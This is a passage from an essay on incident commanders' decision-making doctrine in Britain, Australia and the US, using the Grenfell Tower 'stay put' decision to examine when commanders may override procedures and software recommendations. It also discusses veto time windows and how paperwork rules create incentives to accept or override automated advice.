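British doctrine focuses on how commanders reason and doesn't regulate particular tools. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Decision-making* guidance sets out a decision control process with four stages: situation, plan, decision controls and action. At the decision controls stage, commanders quickly ask themselves why they want to do something, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefit justifies the risk.

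The guidance lets commanders act without first writing a plan, because research with helmet cameras found that they often go straight from assessing a situation to acting. They should run through the controls before acting where feasible, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. Drummond, Bearman and colleagues report in *The Handbook of Decision Making in Incident and Emergency Management*, a 2026 guide for Australian services, that training in these control questions made commanders more deliberate without slowing them down.

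The question about expectations would be especially useful against bad advice from software, because it turns a recommendation into a prediction that the commander can check. The plan to hold the ridge road is based on the assumption that the fire is six kilometres away at three o'clock and will arrive at about seven. A commander who asks what should be visible if that is true may notice that the fire is only five kilometres away. This works only if the screen shows the assumption, because a commander who sees just "hold the ridge road" has much less to check.

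The NFCC expects commanders to be able to justify what they did or chose not to do. Radio messages and notebooks may be enough at small incidents, but large or complex ones need a detailed decision log. The log should include each decision, including decisions to take no action, and the reasons for it based on what the commander knew at the time. If commanders aren't sure how important a decision will turn out to be, they should record it.

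### Operational discretion

British services use the term operational discretion for a justified departure from procedure in rare or exceptional circumstances. It applies when following a procedure would prevent the crew from resolving an incident, or when no procedure fits. National guidance accepts such a departure to save a life or to stop an incident from escalating. It also accepts one when doing nothing could lead other people to put themselves in danger, for example if bystanders are about to attempt a rescue. The commander must be able to explain the decision and should record the reasons.

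The NFCC similarly says that commanders can use professional judgement in situations that procedures don't cover, or where following a procedure may have a negative outcome. This permission is fairly broad, since a commander only needs to expect that the procedure may do harm.

A commander's freedom to reject an automated recommendation depends on whether the service treats it as information or as a procedure. If it is information, the commander can reject it as freely as a report from a crew. If it is a procedure, the commander can reject it only in rare or exceptional circumstances, and that standard may not suit software. Suppose software is right 95 per cent of the time and gives ten independent recommendations at each incident. The chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). About four incidents in ten would therefore include at least one wrong recommendation, so justified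 departures would be too common to count as exceptional.

### "Stay put" at Grenfell Tower

Permission to depart from procedure is of little use to commanders who don't recognise when to use it. Shortly before 1 am on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in London. It spread to the building's exterior cladding, and 72 people died.

The standard advice in blocks of flats like Grenfell Tower was to "stay put". Designers expect the walls, floors and doors to keep a fire inside the flat where it starts, so people in other flats are usually safer at home than on a smoky staircase. At Grenfell, the fire climbed the outside of the tower and entered other flats, so the reason for the advice no longer held.

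The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, by Sir Martin Moore-Bick (2019), concluded that commanders could and should have decided to evacuate the tower between 1.30 and 1.50 a.m., and that doing so would probably have saved lives. The London Fire Brigade did not abandon its stay-put advice to residents until 2.47 a.m.

Commanders were allowed to abandon the "stay put" advice sooner. National guidance already expected them to understand when a tall building might need a partial or full evacuation. But the report found that the brigade had not trained them to recognise that need or to organise an evacuation, and the first commanders had little preparation for a cladding fire. This was a serious gap for officers who decide by recognising familiar situations, because they knew ordinary flat fires, where the usual response was "stay put".

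Like all inquiries, the report is vulnerable to hindsight, and an evacuation down a single smoky staircase would also have been dangerous. But its criticism rests partly on the fire's spread up and around the building, which people outside could see. Drummond and colleagues use Grenfell to show that a decision can follow doctrine and still be bad. They contrast the decision that followed the policy with a senior officer's later decision to contradict it.

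A commander could become attached to software in the same way. After 40 exercises in which the recommendation was right, following it becomes the familiar response. Training for overrides therefore needs examples of failure with recognisable signs, such as an outdated time on the map or a fire that is closer than the display shows. It also needs to give commanders practice in replacing a plan they have rejected.

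Crews and dispatchers also have to learn that the commander has overridden the plan. Control-room staff at Grenfell were advising callers to stay in their flats, and the inquiry found that the brigade had no organised way for them and the commanders to share information. An override at the ridge road could fail for the same reason if the commander orders an evacuation while the software keeps sending the original plan to crews and dispatchers.

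### The Australian guidelines

Australian services received new national guidelines in 2026. In *The Incident and Emergency Management Decision-Making Model, Pitfalls and Safeguards*, Bearman, Drummond and colleagues describe decisions as a cycle of understanding the situation, setting goals, choosing plans, acting and reviewing the results. In their model, decision-makers use intuition throughout and turn to deliberate analysis when it needs correcting or supplementing.

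The model has much in common with the British process, but Drummond and colleagues warn services not to use the British controls in a way that overemphasizes analysis. Attention is limited, and a commander who tries to reason through everything may have none left to notice that a plan is failing. The software could cause this problem if commanders have to work through several screens to reject a recommendation.

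Bearman and colleagues call goals "sticky", meaning that people resist changing them once they have started to act. A goal also affects what people notice, so a commander who has accepted a plan to hold the road may overlook signs that it is time to leave. One safeguard is to choose an event in advance to trigger a review. At the ridge, the commander could accept the plan but reconsider it when the fire crosses a particular creek or at 3.30, whichever comes first. This takes little effort and lets the commander put off deciding whether the software is wrong.

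The Australian guidelines are more critical of procedures than the British ones. Drummond and colleagues distinguish standard operating procedures, which staff must follow, from standard operating guidelines, which offer principles and allow more flexibility. In an Australian survey of emergency managers' decision-making tools, 44 per cent were procedures and 19 per cent were guidelines. The handbook describes procedures as slow and clumsy in operations, and warns that rigid adherence can be catastrophic. It recommends specifying goals, mandatory actions and prohibited actions, and leaving room for judgement about the rest.

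A service could apply the same arrangement to software by making one automated instruction binding, such as an order to leave a building when sensors detect an explosive gas, and treating recommendations about where to attack the fire as advice. The handbook doesn't discuss this, and its chapter on decision-making tools covers checklists, methods of analysis, and alarms, but not software that recommends tactics. The NFCC's guidance on decision-making doesn't cover automated advice either.

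The warning against rigid procedures is sensible, but disasters such as Grenfell can't show how often procedures save people. Most of the cases in the Danish review of preventable deaths involved a departure from protocol. The Australian model draws on decades of research into how people decide and on its developers' operational experience, but neither shows that commanders who use it make better decisions. To test that, a service would have to compare commanders who had trained with the model against others who had not.

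### Full suppression in the United States

Policy can narrow a commander's choices without any software. In April 2026 the US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, told agency leaders to attack fires faster and "use a full suppression strategy" on all types of land. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, called for "prompt, decisive" suppression, balanced with firefighter safety and a clear assessment of the chance of success. The Daily World's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026) reports that federal officials previously had more discretion to let some fires burn under supervision if the fires did not threaten communities.

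Some veterans compare the directions to the Forest Service's old "10 a.m." policy, which aimed to put out every fire by the morning after it was reported. Jane Darnell, who spent more than 30 years with the agency, called full suppression "a promise that can't be kept". Foresters now see a century of suppression as a major cause of today's severe fires, because it left forests dense with fuel.

Other critics are more worried about the crews. Riva Duncan, a former Forest Service fire chief who leads an advocacy group, said that fires had already trapped crews nine times in 2026. Her colleague Bobbie Scopa had heard from young firefighters who felt pressure to act. Timothy Ingalsbee attributed the four deaths in Colorado to the policy.

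The Wildland Fire Service replied that crews kept the same discretion as before. According to Knox, the service said an aggressive first attack means committing more resources early, not accepting more danger for each crew member. It blamed the severe season on a warm winter, little snow and dry vegetation.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different decisions. The directions clearly narrow the discretion of line officers, who might otherwise have chosen to let a remote fire burn. A crew leader can still refuse to attack a dangerous slope, but managers' decisions about whether to fight a fire affect how often crew leaders face that choice. A leader who expects withdrawal to disappoint superiors may also wait longer to withdraw, even though the right to do so hasn't changed.

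The evidence that this happened is weak. Nine entrapments in a year of extreme weather don't show how many there would have been under the old policy. Ingalsbee blamed the policy for the Colorado deaths while federal investigators were still reviewing them. The state foresters of Oregon and Washington said they had seen no sign that the directions made crews take more risks. Oregon's forester also thought the land was too dry to let any fire burn for ecological benefit. Washington's forester warned that goals without a good "leadership tone" on safety could lead to risky decisions.

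American crews have a formal way to refuse an assignment they consider unsafe. The agencies could compare how often crews used it before and after April 2026 in similar weather, though fewer refusals might mean either safer assignments or more pressure not to refuse. Confidential interviews with crew leaders soon after a fire would help show which.

The directions could also change what software recommends. If headquarters requires full suppression, an optimiser will compare only ways to put the fire out. Managers would keep the right to override its recommendation, but they could no longer choose to let the fire burn, the option that mattered most to some of them.

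### Seconds to decide

A right to override is useful only if the commander has time to notice a recommendation, see what is wrong with it and respond. A service could measure how long this takes by including wrong recommendations in exercises. Suppose half the commanders who reject the bad advice do so within three minutes, and nine in ten within six. A two-minute veto window would then be too short for most of them, even if the software's "stop" button works.

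The service could extend the veto to six minutes or make the software wait for approval. Some actions, such as closing a valve to stop a gas leak, can't wait that long. For those, the service has in effect chosen to automate the decision, and it shouldn't blame a commander who had no real chance to intervene. It can still limit the harm by automating only actions that crews can undo. Article 14's power to "reverse" an output is useful while engines are driving to the ridge road, but of little use once crews have set fire to the vegetation beside it.

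A commander who has only seconds can't write an explanation before acting. The British process sensibly allows the check to follow the action when necessary. The officer who pulled his crew out of the house with the basement fire could have radioed "everyone out" and recorded later what had seemed wrong.

The reasons people record after a decision aren't always the real ones. Drummond and colleagues write that, under a Queensland police model in which every decision is supposed to be deliberate, officers who decide by intuition may later reinterpret the decision to fit the model. A service should therefore accept "something didn't fit" as an honest entry, and then help the commander work out what it was.

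### When only overrides need a reason

If commanders have to justify overrides but not acceptances, they have a reason to accept advice they doubt. The override rule can show how large this effect might be. In the first ridge road example, following a wrong recommendation caused a loss of 10, overriding a right one caused a loss of 2, and delay added 0.4. The service wanted commanders to override if there was more than a 20 per cent chance that the recommendation was wrong.

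Now suppose that the paperwork and the fear of criticism feel as bad to the commander as a loss of 3, and that the commander otherwise cares about the same losses as the service. The threshold becomes (2 + 0.4 + 3) / (10 + 2), or 0.45. Commanders who think they have a 30 or 40 per cent chance of being right will stay silent, although the service would want them to speak up. (The figure of 3 is invented, like the others.)

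If accepting the recommendation carried the same burden, that would add 3 to both sides and the threshold would return to 0.20. The NFCC's approach to decision logs is similar, because it asks commanders to justify important decisions whether or not they depart from procedure. A commander who accepts a recommendation to hold the road could log the decision in one spoken sentence, such as "holding the road because the front is still beyond the creek". Saying this would also make the commander check where the front is.

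Requiring the same paperwork for accepting and overriding a recommendation won't make commanders fear criticism equally for both choices if supervisors read only the entries about overrides. Supervisors would also need to review some accepted recommendations, including ones that turned out well, because otherwise a commander who follows bad advice and gets lucky will never have to explain the decision.
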